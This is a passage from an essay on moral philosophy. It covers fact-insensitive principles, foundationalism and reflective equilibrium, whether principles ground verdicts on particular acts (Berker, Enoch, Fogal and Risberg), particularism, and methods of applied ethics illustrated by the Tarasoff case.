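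This is hard to accept. If the man who favours ginger-haired people cannot prove that he is right, perhaps he should stop claiming to know it. But he could admit his ignorance and still take the larger share because he wants it. To show that he owes the others a reason, we seem to need a principle about how to act, such as "treat people only in ways you can justify to them". Ronzoni and Valentini acknowledge that they have only sketched how a principle about theorising could lead to principles for action.

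They are right, though, that Cohen's thesis alone doesn't refute constructivism. He would also have to show that principles about theorising can never be enough, or else argue that we do know some moral facts, which would draw him into the disputes he wanted to avoid. Bertram suggests that followers of Rawls could concede that the most basic principles are fact-insensitive. They could still think that a constructivist procedure is the best way to discover those principles, and that it produces the rules we need for running a society.

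### When the facts change

A derived principle can change when the facts change, even if every principle above it stays the same. Johannsen gives an example in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*. Suppose citizens should distribute some good equally and should also promote one another's interests. Suppose also that equality would make everyone worse off, because talented people won't use their talents without extra pay. Johannsen infers that citizens should permit only inequalities that benefit everyone. If talented people became willing to work just as hard for equal pay, this argument for permitting inequality would fail. The two higher principles would be unaffected, and citizens could now satisfy both.

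The rule that lets doctors warn potential victims is also open to revision, because a rule consequentialist accepts it only for its results. If violent patients stopped talking to doctors once they heard of the rule, and more people were killed as a result, she would have to give it up, though her standard for judging rules would not change. Mill thought many everyday moral rules could be improved in this way as people learned more. Johannsen adds that higher principles are especially useful when circumstances change, because someone who knows only the old rule cannot work out what should replace it.

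Cohen called rules that people adopt for their effects "rules of regulation". Such rules can serve other values as well as justice, so a society may do well to adopt a rule that does not state what justice requires.

A derived principle doesn't always have to be given up when one of its supporting facts turns out to be false, since it may have other support. Someone who learns that promises matter little to people's projects may still think that breaking them is a kind of deceit. She may also never have regarded the principle as derived. One way to check is to ask whether she would still accept it if the fact were different. Ross's case of the two dying men is a test of this kind, in which breaking the promise would have no effect on other people's trust. Ross thought the duty to keep the promise remained, so for him it could not depend on that effect.

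This test is hard to apply when the imagined facts are very strange. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to ask which principles we would accept for beings who were like human adults but normally lived only 24 hours. Mandle thinks we have a better chance of understanding justice if we take some facts about ourselves for granted.

Evidence about what is likely to happen can also answer an objection to a derived principle without answering a similar objection to a fundamental one. Cohen imagined someone who opposes society adopting utilitarianism because it might one day require slavery. We could reassure her by proving that slavery would never maximise happiness. But she might object instead that even if slavery did maximise happiness, this would not be a good reason to introduce it. The proof would not answer that objection, because she is only supposing, for the sake of argument, that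 slavery maximises happiness.

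## Whether justification runs from principles to cases

Cohen argued that a person's reasons for her principles end in a principle that no fact supports. Even if he was right, she may have no good reason to accept that last principle. What makes a moral belief reasonable is a question for epistemology, and philosophers disagree about whether justification has to run from general principles to particular cases.

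### The regress of reasons

Fanselow (2011), in *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, imagines Jane telling Sarah that active euthanasia is wrong. Sarah asks why she believes this, and Jane answers that it is wrong to cause someone's death intentionally. Sarah can then ask why she believes that, and can repeat the question for each new answer. Jane's answers must go on forever, return to something she has already said, or stop. Nobody can have infinitely many reasons in mind, and a circular argument assumes what it is supposed to show. If Jane stops, her last belief seems to have no support, and so the beliefs that depend on it seem to have none either.

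Epistemic foundationalists think Jane may stop, because some beliefs, called basic beliefs, do not need support from other beliefs. Beliefs that depend on basic beliefs for support are called derived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives experience and reason as the usual sources of basic beliefs. Someone who feels hungry does not infer it from anything, and someone who knows what a rooster is needs no evidence that roosters are male. The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that foundationalists may be right about perception, but sees no good reason to think we have a faculty that supplies basic moral beliefs. He concludes that the regress leaves us with no justified moral beliefs.

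Sidgwick was a foundationalist who started from very general axioms, but basic beliefs need not be general. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau counts some quite specific judgements as self-evident, such as that it is wrong to taunt and threaten the vulnerable, or to sell another person's secrets solely for personal gain. Someone could go further and treat a verdict about a single case as basic, such as that this doctor should warn the person this patient has threatened. She might then accept a general principle about confidentiality only because it fits many such verdicts. Her principle would be derived from the verdicts, even if it explained why they were true.

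### Self-evidence without certainty

Fanselow distinguishes two versions of moral foundationalism. On the strong version, anyone who adequately understands a self-evident moral claim has a justification for believing it that nothing could defeat. She could therefore reasonably keep believing it even if it clashed with everything else she believed, which is hard to accept. On the weak version, which most foundationalists now hold, understanding the claim still justifies believing it, but other evidence could defeat that justification. The philosopher Michael Huemer compares moral intuitions to perception. Someone who sees a glass of water on the table has good reason to believe it is there, but should reconsider if her hand passes through it.

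Robert Audi defines self-evidence in a way that suits such a view. For him, a self-evident proposition is a truth that we are justified in believing if we understand it adequately and believe it because of that understanding. Such a truth need not be obvious. Many people have to think for a moment to see why there could be no first cousins if nobody had ever had a brother or sister, and some mathematical truths take years of training to understand. In ethics, self-interest can also keep people from recognising such truths, so Audi argues in *Intuition and its place in ethics* (2015) that rational people can disagree even about what is self-evident.

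Unlike Ross, Audi suggests that a self-evident principle might also follow from a theory. *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant* explains that Ross sometimes wrote as if a proposition that needs no proof cannot have one. Audi thinks that deriving Ross's duties, for example from Kant's requirement to treat people as ends, could give them further justification. If the derivation failed, we would still have the justification that comes from understanding the duties.

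This account claims less than the older one, which makes it easier to defend but harder to use. Kappel (2002) points out that, on Audi's view, someone may understand a self-evident claim without believing it, or believe it because it is self-evident without noticing that it is. This makes it difficult to show that any moral claim is self-evident, since neither believing the claim nor doubting it settles the question. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, recommends that intuitionists drop self-evidence and rely only on intuitions.

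### Disagreement between equals

Fanselow thinks disagreement is a problem even for weak foundationalists. Suppose five friends split a restaurant bill equally, with a 20% tip. I work out in my head that we each owe $43, and a friend who is right as often as I am gets $45. Most people think I should suspend judgement until I have further reason to trust my answer.

Suppose my friend and I hear about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him immediately strikes me as wrong, but my friend thinks it is permissible. If she is as intelligent, well informed and honest as I am, Fanselow thinks I again need a further reason. I might find one in the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming an innocent person as a means to a good end but sometimes allows harm as a side effect. But I also need a reason to believe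 that doctrine, so the regress begins again.

Philosophers disagree in this way about most claims that anyone has called self-evident. Deontologists reject Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence. Ross's duty not to lie is less controversial, but act utilitarians disagree with him about cases where a lie would produce exactly as much happiness as the truth and no other duty applies. Ross's view implies that we must tell the truth in such cases, while act utilitarians think either is permissible. Hardly anyone rejects Shafer-Landau's examples except nihilists such as J. L. Mackie, who thought that no moral claims are true.

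The comparison with the restaurant bill is imperfect because I know from earlier dinners that my friend is good at arithmetic, but we have no similar record of who has been right about morality. If someone sees nothing wrong with selling a friend's secrets, I may reasonably conclude that he is a poor judge of such things. Fanselow accepts that we can dismiss some people in this way, such as an intelligent man who keeps making demeaning comments about women. But he replies that philosophers who reject Ross's duties usually do so for theoretical reasons, not because they are insensitive to dishonesty.

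This seems right, so understanding a moral claim is often not enough to justify believing it once we know who disagrees. But understanding may still give a belief a little justification of its own, and several such beliefs might together supply the further reasons that Fanselow asks for.

### Reflective equilibrium

Fanselow recommends the method of reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls took the idea partly from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had applied it to logic. Goodman thought that we amend a rule of inference if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rawls's method runs roughly as follows:

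1. We collect our considered judgements, meaning those we make when we are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They may be about particular cases, rules or very abstract principles.
2. We look for principles that account for these judgements and also cover cases we are less sure about.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one or the other. Rawls treated the injustice of racial discrimination as a fixed point, but only provisionally.
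4. We consider other principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as psychology, economics or the nature of persons.
5. We go back and forth until everything fits together.

A person who matches principles to her initial judgements, with only minor changes, reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium, a tidier version of what she already believed. A wide equilibrium also requires the fourth step. The American philosopher Norman Daniels did most to develop the wide version. In 1979 he described it as coherence among one person's considered moral judgements, moral principles and relevant background theories (quoted in Rettig 2017, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every possible principle and argument, and he compared his theory with only a few others.

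In *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who wants to know how a society should distribute wealth. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, and that governments should tax people to provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that the American economic system is unjust, but she sets this belief aside because it may come only from envy of the superrich. She considers two principles. One requires society to maximise total well-being. The other, which is close to Rawls's, requires fair access to opportunities and lets people keep what they deserve under rules that do most for the worst off.

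Oona also believes that nobody is responsible for their actions, because everything people do is determined. This background belief supports the first principle, since if nobody is responsible, nobody deserves a reward for working hard. But she is more confident about rewarding hard work than about metaphysics, and she comes across an argument that people can be entitled to what they earn without deserving it. So she accepts the second principle, but replaces "deserve" with "are entitled to". She also decides that taxes should pay for education and healthcare, rather than guarantee everyone a good life.

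Someone else could have started with the same beliefs, given up the one about hard work, and become a utilitarian. The method does not guarantee that people will agree, or even that one person can reach only one equilibrium. Scanlon advises finding the point at which two people diverged and asking whether either made a mistake there.

Philosophers also disagree about which judgements should count. Rawls left out those that people are unsure of, but Knight objects in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that this can distort the result. Suppose one principle fits ten judgements that I hold with little confidence, and a rival fits only one judgement, of which I am certain. If I discard the ten at the start, I will favour the rival, even though the ten together might have outweighed the one.

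Daniels added the requirement that background theories draw on judgements other than those that already support the principles, to prevent circular support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* illustrates why this is needed. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to match. She then argues for the principle by claiming that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody ever chooses freely. If her only reason for denying free choice is her original conviction, the argument gives the principle no support beyond that conviction.

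### Does the method only organise our prejudices?

R. M. Hare complained that prejudice might have produced the forces that reflective equilibrium balances, and that "no amount of reflection can make that a solid basis for morality". Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that our judgements about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive. He thought it might be best to forget all these judgements and start again from something as close as possible to self-evident axioms.

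Daniels answered such critics by pointing out that a wide equilibrium does more than systematise a fixed set of judgements. As Rettig quotes him, "No one type of considered moral judgment is held immune to revision." If a historian shows me that I condemn some sexual practice only because of a religion I no longer believe in, I can count this against my judgement and may give it up. Knight would also require us to compare our views with other people's and to seek out experiences that might correct a bias. For a white middle-class man, this might mean watching a film about the lives of black working-class women. Knight admits that some prejudices will survive all this, but thinks no other method could be guaranteed to remove them.

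Singer's alternative has the same problem, because axioms can also reflect prejudice and people disagree about them too. If Fanselow is right, we need further reasons to accept even an axiom, and these may come partly from judgements about cases.

Psychological evidence gives the critics a stronger argument. In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that we can include such findings among our background theories and correct for them. This helps people who know about the findings, but Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that others will go on relying on the distorted judgements. They add that we need moral beliefs to decide which influences are distortions.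 For example, natural selection has probably encouraged us to believe that our relatives' survival is good, but that belief is probably true.

Singer thinks a method that can absorb every criticism is close to empty. Scanlon concedes that this is largely correct, but he says that under this method we may not decide in advance that some class of judgements is justified on other grounds, or exclude any class of considered judgements from the start. Singer proposed doing both when he recommended that we trust axioms and ignore cases.

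### Whether coherence is enough

Most philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together and that none of them is basic. Foundationalists compare justification to a building, in which each floor rests on the one below. Fanselow suggests that coherentists can compare it to a spider's web, in which each thread helps to hold up the others. Rawls seems to have thought of his theory this way, since he denied that anyone could deduce a conception of justice from self-evident premises and appealed instead to "the mutual support of many considerations".

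Rettig thinks a coherentist method differs from foundationalism because it cannot include any beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs. On his view, even the considered judgements we begin with depend on background beliefs, such as the belief that we judge reliably when we are calm and well informed. Daniels thought reflective equilibrium differed from foundationalism because it allows us to revise any judgement, but Rettig observes that weak foundationalists allow this too.

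The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected that fitting beliefs together does not make them more likely to be true unless some of them are credible to begin with, since even a novel can be coherent. A simple calculation shows what is right about this objection. Suppose a car could equally well be any of ten colours, and two witnesses independently report that it was green. If each is only guessing, the chance that it was green is still 10%. If instead each is right half the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other nine colours, one report makes the chance 50% and two make it 90%. Agreement can therefore make the reports much more credible, but only if they have some credibility on their own.

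Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that defenders of reflective equilibrium should be weak foundationalists of a modest kind. They think a considered judgement has some credibility because of how we formed it, and that coherence with our other beliefs can add to it. This seems the best version of the method, but moral judgements are less independent than the two witnesses. If many of mine come from the same upbringing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and Singer's worry about prejudice still has some force here.

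Knight also finds a foundationalist element in the method. He imagines two complete, perfectly coherent moral outlooks that contradict each other. Coherence does not favour either, so if a person is justified in accepting one of them, this must be because she believes it. A coherentist can reply that a person's justified beliefs must be among the beliefs she holds, but this does not make holding a belief a reason for it. Knight's example shows that the method works on a person's own convictions, but it leaves open whether those convictions have any credibility of their own.

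### Four accounts compared

Axiomatic systems, foundationalism, Kagan's levels of factors and theories, and coherentism all concern how the parts of ethics depend on one another. They do not all answer the same question, because one part can come before another in a proof, in an explanation or in a person's reasons for belief.

| Account | What comes first | What links the parts | Can cases correct principles? | What happens if we give up an element |
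|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic system | The axioms, in the order of proof | Entailment | Not by a proof inside the system, but anyone who rejects a theorem must reject an axiom | Without an axiom, some theorems lose their proofs, though they may still be true |
| Epistemic foundationalism | Basic beliefs, which may be about principles or cases | Evidential support | Yes, if some beliefs about cases have justification of their own | Derived beliefs lose their justification unless they have other support |
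| Kagan's layers | The foundational theory, in the order of explanation | Explanation | Yes, because a theory that generates implausible factors becomes less plausible | Without the theory, the factors need a new explanation, but we may still accept them |
| Coherentism | Nothing | Mutual support | Yes, and principles can correct judgements about cases | The remaining beliefs lose some support, and we may have to revise them |

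Suppose a doctor accepts her hospital's axiom that doctors must never reveal a secret, but becomes convinced that she should warn the person her patient has threatened. The axiom entails that she should not, so she has to give up either the axiom or her conviction. A foundationalist would ask how well each belief is justified apart from the other. A coherentist would ask which fits better with all her other beliefs, including those about promises and preventing deaths.

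A person can combine an axiomatic theory with either view. Someone might state utilitarianism as a single axiom and deduce verdicts about lying and charity from it and the facts. She might accept the axiom only because these verdicts fit her considered judgements better than those of any rival theory. Her reasons for belief would then run largely from the verdicts to the axiom, in the opposite direction to her proofs. Bertrand Russell noticed the same thing in mathematics, where people often believe the premises because they can see that the consequences are true. Conversely, Ross was a foundationalist but had no axiomatic system.

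Kagan accepts foundations in ethics but rejects epistemic foundationalism. His foundational theories explain the factors, but they also need justification. In *Shelly Kagan on Deriving a Moral System* (1998), he describes defending a moral theory as seeing how well it fits a wide variety of judgements, including those about cases, principles and what counts as an adequate explanation.

Kagan rejects foundationalism partly because support can run in both directions between a theory and the factors it generates. This is a good reason to reject the view that support runs only upwards from a fixed base, but a weak foundationalist can agree that beliefs with some credibility of their own also support one another. Kagan writes that a foundational theory helps to justify a list of factors if the theory has "any independent plausibility". If that plausibility does not come entirely from the theory's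 fit with other beliefs, his view is close to weak foundationalism.

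## Whether principles explain why particular acts are right

A foundational theory in Kagan's sense explains why factors such as promises and harms matter. We can also ask why a particular act is right or wrong. Suppose Tom tells his sister that he has posted her letter, knowing that it is still in his pocket. His act is pro tanto wrong because it is a lie. Philosophers call this relation grounding, and say that the fact that the act is a lie grounds the fact that it is wrong. Grounds can be full or partial. The fact that a ball is crimson fully grounds the fact that it is red, because being crimson is enough to make it red. But the fact that it is crimson only partly grounds the fact that it is red and round.

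Most people also accept the principle that lying is wrong. This principle might be part of what makes Tom's act wrong, along with the fact that it was a lie, or it might only state that lies are wrong because they are lies. (Cohen instead asked why a fact supports a principle.) People often talk as if principles were part of the explanation. Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, asks why he is obliged to be faithful to his wife, and answers that he made a promise and promises ought to be kept.

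The issue matters especially to non-naturalists, who think that natural facts do not fully ground all moral facts. If every verdict on an act rests partly on a principle, and the most basic principles rest on nothing else, those principles could be the moral facts that natural facts do not fully ground.

### Berker's dilemma

The American philosopher Selim Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that principles play no such part. He considers both forms of principle that Väyrynen described, the bare generalisation and the kind that also identifies what makes an act wrong. For lying, they are:

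- Necessity version: necessarily, if an act is a lie, then it is pro tanto wrong.
- Making version: necessarily, if an act is a lie, then that makes it pro tanto wrong.

The necessity version specifies which acts are wrong in every possible world, but does not explain why they are wrong. Necessarily, anything red and round is red, but this fact and the fact that a ball is red and round do not explain why the ball is red. Berker gives a moral example in his teaching notes, *Meeting 8* (2021). Necessarily, breaking a promise on a Tuesday is pro tanto wrong, but the day does not help to make it wrong.

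The making version does describe an explanation. But "makes" must mean "fully makes", because the principle is supposed to specify everything needed for the act to be wrong. So if the principle is true, the fact that Tom's act is a lie is enough to make it wrong, and the principle is redundant. Berker accepts that some grounds are redundant, but he denies that principles could have a special explanatory role if the explanation is complete without them.

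Someone might try to avoid this with a principle that refers to itself, such as "If an act is a lie, then that fact and this very principle together make it wrong." To find what "this very principle" refers to, we have to return to the whole sentence, which contains the same phrase, and so on without end. Berker compares a simpler case of this kind to the sentence "This sentence is true". We can consistently suppose that sentence to be true or not true, and nothing else settles which it is.

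Perhaps the principle instead explains why being a lie makes Tom's act wrong. Berker objects that generalisations do not usually explain their instances. In Robinson's example, the fact that all the coins in his pocket are pennies does not explain why any one of them is a penny. If anything, the facts about the individual coins explain the generalisation. Berker therefore suggests that principles may only summarise the explanations of particular acts. This resembles the view, inspired by Hume, that laws of nature only summarise what happens. Berker's principles differ from Humean laws in that they summarise what makes acts right or wrong, not just which things occur together.

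Robinson instead uses the pennies to argue that principles are not generalisations. He is convinced that principles do explain our obligations, including those we would have had in other circumstances. If he had promised to feed his neighbours' cats, he would have been obliged to feed them, because promises ought to be kept. But a coin on his desk would not have become a penny if he had put it in his pocket. He concludes that principles may be rules, relations between properties, or dispositions.

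Even a principle that is only a summary may explain something in another sense. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2024), in *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism*, argues that we can explain why one killing is wrong by showing that it belongs to a larger pattern of wrongful killings. He accepts that the principle contributes nothing further to making the killing wrong, but sees no reason to think that explanations of what makes an act wrong matter more than explanations that cite a pattern. He seems right about how people use the word "explain", but this doesn't undermine Berker's conclusion, which is about what makes acts wrong.

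### Enoch's two kinds of grounding

In *How Principles Ground*, David Enoch (2019) answers Berker by distinguishing normative from metaphysical grounding. Suppose you ought to send a paper by Friday because you promised to. Your promise fully grounds this duty normatively, but the duty's full metaphysical ground also includes the principle that promising to do something makes it the case that you ought to do it. If "makes" in this principle refers only to normative grounding, the principle no longer implies that it is redundant in the metaphysical explanation.

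A parking fine can illustrate the analogy Enoch draws with law. If a driver asks why she owes the fine, it is enough to tell her that she parked on a double yellow line. But someone who asks how parking there can create a debt at all also needs to know that the council passed a rule against it.

Berker objects that if normative and metaphysical grounding are separate, it is a mystery why a principle about one should help to produce the other. He compares them to descent by blood and descent through a chain of doctoral supervisors. We could connect them by defining normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned. But then the principle about promises would mean that a promise and some principle together ground the duty. That second principle would have to be the principle about promises, which would therefore again refer to itself.

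Enoch connects the two kinds of grounding without defining one in terms of the other. He says it is in the nature of moral grounding that, whenever a principle and some natural facts metaphysically ground a moral fact, the natural facts alone fully ground it morally. In *Meeting 8*, Berker replies that calling this connection part of something's nature does not make it less mysterious. He also thinks Enoch answers the wrong question, because Enoch says what follows if the promise and the principle metaphysically ground the duty, when the question was how they could ground it.

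This second objection seems good. We understand how a council's rule can make someone owe a fine, because people give the council authority and officials enforce its decisions. But a non-naturalist does not think that anyone enacted the principle about promises, so we need another account of how it contributes to the duty.

### Why acts that are alike have the same moral status

Even if Berker's dilemma is sound, his own view may leave supervenience unexplained. Most philosophers accept supervenience, the thesis that two acts or people cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg imagine a good man, Matti, and another man, Folke, who has all the same natural properties. Folke must then be good too.

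Fogal and Risberg can easily explain why two people with the same natural properties, such as Matti and Folke, cannot differ in whether they are good. They think that whether someone is good depends on his natural properties and on moral principles. The two men have the same natural properties, and the basic principles could not have been different, so nothing could make one man good and the other not. On Berker's view, Matti's properties fully explain why he is good, and Folke's fully explain why he is, but these are separate facts. A general principle is true only if such facts happen to match in every possible world, which Fogal and Risberg call "a kind of modal miracle".

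Berker could appeal to Formality, a principle proposed by the American philosopher Gideon Rosen. Roughly, if a thing's having one property fully explains why it has a second, then anything else with the first property also has the second, for the same reason. Fogal and Risberg reply that Formality is itself general, so Berker would again have to regard it as a summary of cases that happen to match.

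This is a real difficulty, but Fogal and Risberg also leave something unexplained. They admit that non-naturalists have to accept the basic moral principles as necessary without further explanation. Formality at least isn't specifically about morality. If one ball is red because it is crimson, then any other crimson ball is red for the same reason, and many people will think this is part of what it means for one thing to explain another. Someone who accepts Formality on this basis needs only one unexplained principle, whereas a non-naturalist follower of Ross needs one for each basic duty.

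### Laws that are not among the grounds

Fogal and Risberg also reply to the dilemma itself. They think an explanation has three parts: the features of the act, the verdict, and a principle that connects them. Causal explanations seem to have a similar structure, since a law of nature may help to explain why a window broke when a stone hit it, but only the stone was a cause. If the "full grounds" of a verdict include only the features, then being a lie can fully ground the wrongness of Tom's act, and we still need the principle to connect the two.

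To state such a principle, they borrow a symbol from the philosopher Martin Glazier:

*x* is a lie <<ₓ *x* is wrong.

This means roughly that being a lie makes a thing wrong. It is general, but it is not a statement about all the lies there are, so individual lies do not explain it, and it could be true even if nobody ever lied. Berker finds it suspicious that ordinary language cannot express such a basic feature of reality. Fogal and Risberg answer with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's comparison of ordinary language to a pocket knife, which is useful for many things but too crude for some. Their answer is more convincing, since physicists often need symbols for things that ordinary language cannot express precisely. But introducing a symbol does not explain how a law connects a lie with its wrongness, and Fogal and Risberg suggest that we may have to take the idea of such a law as basic.

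Fogal and Risberg also describe an alternative that they call moral platonism. On this view, "lying is wrong" ascribes wrongness to a kind of act, and Tom's act is wrong because it belongs to a wrong kind. "MLK's assassination was wrong, and so is lying" sounds a little like a pun, which suggests that we use "wrong" in one sense for particular acts and in another for kinds. The principle is then about lying itself, and does not imply that being a lie is enough to make a particular act wrong. But lying on a Tuesday is presumably also a wrong kind of act, so the platonist still has to say which facts about kinds explain anything. Fogal and Risberg admit that this is hard, but point out that the same problem arises for other statements about kinds.

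Haderlie and Litland (2024), in *Grounding Legalism*, go further and deny that moral laws are facts. They compare a law to a machine that takes in propositions and produces others. The law about lying would take in "Tom's act is a lie" and produce "Tom's act is wrong". They also compare laws to rules of inference, which Carroll's tortoise mistook for extra premises. In their view, for one fact to ground another just is for some law to relate the two. Berker's dilemma concerns what a principle means, so it does not arise if laws are relations rather than statements.

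Haderlie and Litland can also distinguish normative from metaphysical grounding without making them unrelated, which is what Enoch's critics accuse him of doing. They hold that there is one general relation of grounding, which is normative when the law involved is a normative law. Their disagreement with Berker is smaller than it looks, because they agree that laws do not help to ground particular verdicts if "law" means a general fact such as the principle of utility. They think only the relation behind that fact helps to ground the verdicts. But they do not define what a law is, so a reader who finds such relations mysterious will still prefer Berker's summaries.

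Elliot Salinger offers a moral reason for keeping laws out of the grounds. Two doctors might each warn a person whom a patient has threatened, Dr Lee because the person might otherwise be killed, and Dr Novak only because she wants to do whatever is right and has worked out that a warning is right. Philosophers say that Dr Lee cares about what is right *de re*, meaning the things that in fact make acts right, while Dr Novak cares about it *de dicto*, under the description "right". Many people think Dr Lee's act has more moral worth.

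Salinger argues, roughly, that if a moral law is one of the grounds of Dr Lee's duty to warn of the danger, it is hard to explain why she seems to deserve full credit for doing so. She never thinks about moral laws, so she would be responding to only part of what makes her act right. If the danger grounds the duty, and the law only explains why it does, then she responds to everything that makes the warning right.

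The argument assumes that full credit depends on responding to all the grounds of an act's rightness. Someone who counts laws among the grounds could reply that credit depends only on responding to the natural grounds, but would have to explain why. Some philosophers also doubt that Dr Novak deserves less credit, because it is no accident when someone who is trying to do right succeeds. The argument therefore gives non-naturalists some reason to treat laws as connections, but it does not show that such laws exist. *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* (Van Doorn, 2023) describes a related dispute about whether non-naturalists must say, implausibly, that acts are wrong because of some peculiar extra item in the world.

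### Particularism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality needs principles at all. On this view, called particularism, a feature that counts against one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favour. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to return it to you, not even one that my duty to the library outweighs. Similarly, a false statement in a bluffing game is not even slightly wrong, and may be good because it makes the game more fun.

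If Dancy is right, there are no pro tanto duties of Ross's kind, since each of those rests on a feature that always counts the same way. Dancy concludes that people can think well about morality without principles, by looking closely at each case. Some bioethicists work in a similar way when they compare a new case with ones they have already settled. Berker, by contrast, can accept that some principles are true without exception, though he thinks explanation starts with particular acts.

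Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that there is a general explanation of why a feature counts in favour of an act in one case and not in another. For example, borrowing something gives us a reason to return it to the lender if the lender was entitled to it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can include such conditions. It might be a principle that pleasure counts in favour of an act only if the pleasure is not sadistic. Pleasure would then count differently in different cases, as Dancy says, but the principle would have no exceptions. Ross could also reply that he derived the duty not to lie from more basic duties such as fidelity. Bluffing does not breach fidelity, so fidelity itself need not count differently in different cases.

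This shows that Dancy's examples are compatible with principles, but it doesn't show that anyone could state those principles in full. If I have borrowed a gun and the lender now wants to shoot someone with it, he may still be entitled to it, but it is doubtful that I have any reason to return it. Some generalists therefore accept principles that hold only under suitable conditions, without listing all the conditions. Robinson mentions Väyrynen's "hedged" principles and the "defeasible" ones of Mark Lance and Margaret Little.

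Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued that there must at least be a pattern among right acts, because we learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. A particularist can answer that we may recognise a pattern that we can't state as a principle, as we can often see a family resemblance that we can't describe. This is a fair answer, but a particularist who gives it accepts that the verdicts are less independent of one another than talk of judging case by case may suggest.

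The dispute also bears on what counts as a full explanation. Fogal and Risberg, like many philosophers, assume that a full ground guarantees whatever it grounds. If they are right, and some lies are not wrong at all, then being a lie cannot fully ground the wrongness of Tom's act. The full ground would also have to include the fact that he and his sister were not playing a bluffing game, and this combined feature might count against every act that has it. Dancy would resist this, because he distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be a reason. On his view, the absence of a game allows the lie to count against Tom's act but is not itself something bad about the act. Haderlie and Litland can allow for this distinction by letting a law relate grounds, background conditions and a verdict. Such a law would apply to every case that met its conditions, but a particularist would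 still doubt that anyone could list all the conditions.

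## From general principles to particular cases: methods of applied ethics

Particularists like Dancy think people can judge a case well without principles. Most people who write about medical or business ethics do rely on principles, but they disagree about how to get from a principle to a verdict. Philosophers have proposed several methods since the 1970s, when the term "applied ethics" came into use. We can apply each to the case of the doctor whose patient has threatened someone.

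### Applying a theory

On the application model, a moral theory and the facts together entail a verdict. The American philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Every act of kind A is obligatory.
2. This act is of kind A.
3. So this act is obligatory.

Joseph Fletcher, one of the first bioethicists, used utilitarianism to argue for euthanasia. He claimed that permitting it would prevent much needless suffering and save scarce medical resources. DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, thinks ethicists argue from a general theory like this less often than one might expect.

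One reason is that every theory is controversial. Most ethicists are not utilitarians, and even utilitarians disagree about what well-being is and whether to judge acts directly or by rules. These disagreements matter because the theories have different implications. Classic libertarians, for example, favour permissive gun laws, while most consequentialists favour much stricter ones. Even someone who is sure of her theory must persuade colleagues who reject it.

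Theories are also often too general to settle a case. Kant held that we should treat human beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. DeGrazia thinks this principle is too abstract to help an emergency department decide whether to give priority to the patients who arrived first, those in greatest need or those most likely to benefit. It does seem possible to follow any of these policies without treating anyone merely as a means.

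Applying a principle is also difficult because we first have to describe the facts in moral terms. A rule against killing applies only to killings, and people disagree about whether destroying a non-viable embryo is one. Beauchamp points out that we can't choose the relevant facts and rules by deduction. Suppose the doctor accepts the rule that she may reveal a secret only to prevent serious harm to someone. She has only heard a man say that he will hurt a particular person. She must judge whether this amounts to a serious danger and whether a warning would prevent it before she can make the deduction, which is then trivial.

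DeGrazia also explains how ethicists manage without a theory. He thinks a good argument starts from a "sturdy norm", which the audience already holds with confidence, and adds a new idea or fact that leads to an unexpected conclusion. In 1971 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine that someone had kidnapped them and connected them for nine months to a famous violinist who needed the use of their kidneys. She expected readers to agree that it would be permissible to disconnect themselves, and argued that many abortions are relevantly similar. In 1989 Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein used data from Canada to argue that the United States could provide healthcare for everyone without spending more. Their argument required readers only to want both universal care and limited costs.

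We are often more confident of widely accepted moral norms than of any theory that might explain them. But a norm that everyone in the audience accepts may still be wrong, and we will not correct it by arguing from it.

### The Tarasoff decision

We can compare the doctor's case with Prosenjit Poddar's killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. According to her parents, Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify, when she came home from Brazil. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, but they thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter and told staff to destroy the copies and take no steps to confine Poddar.

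A lower court had dismissed the parents' claim, so the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether their allegations, if true, could make the therapists liable. The majority held that they could. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should determine this by the standards of the profession, must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

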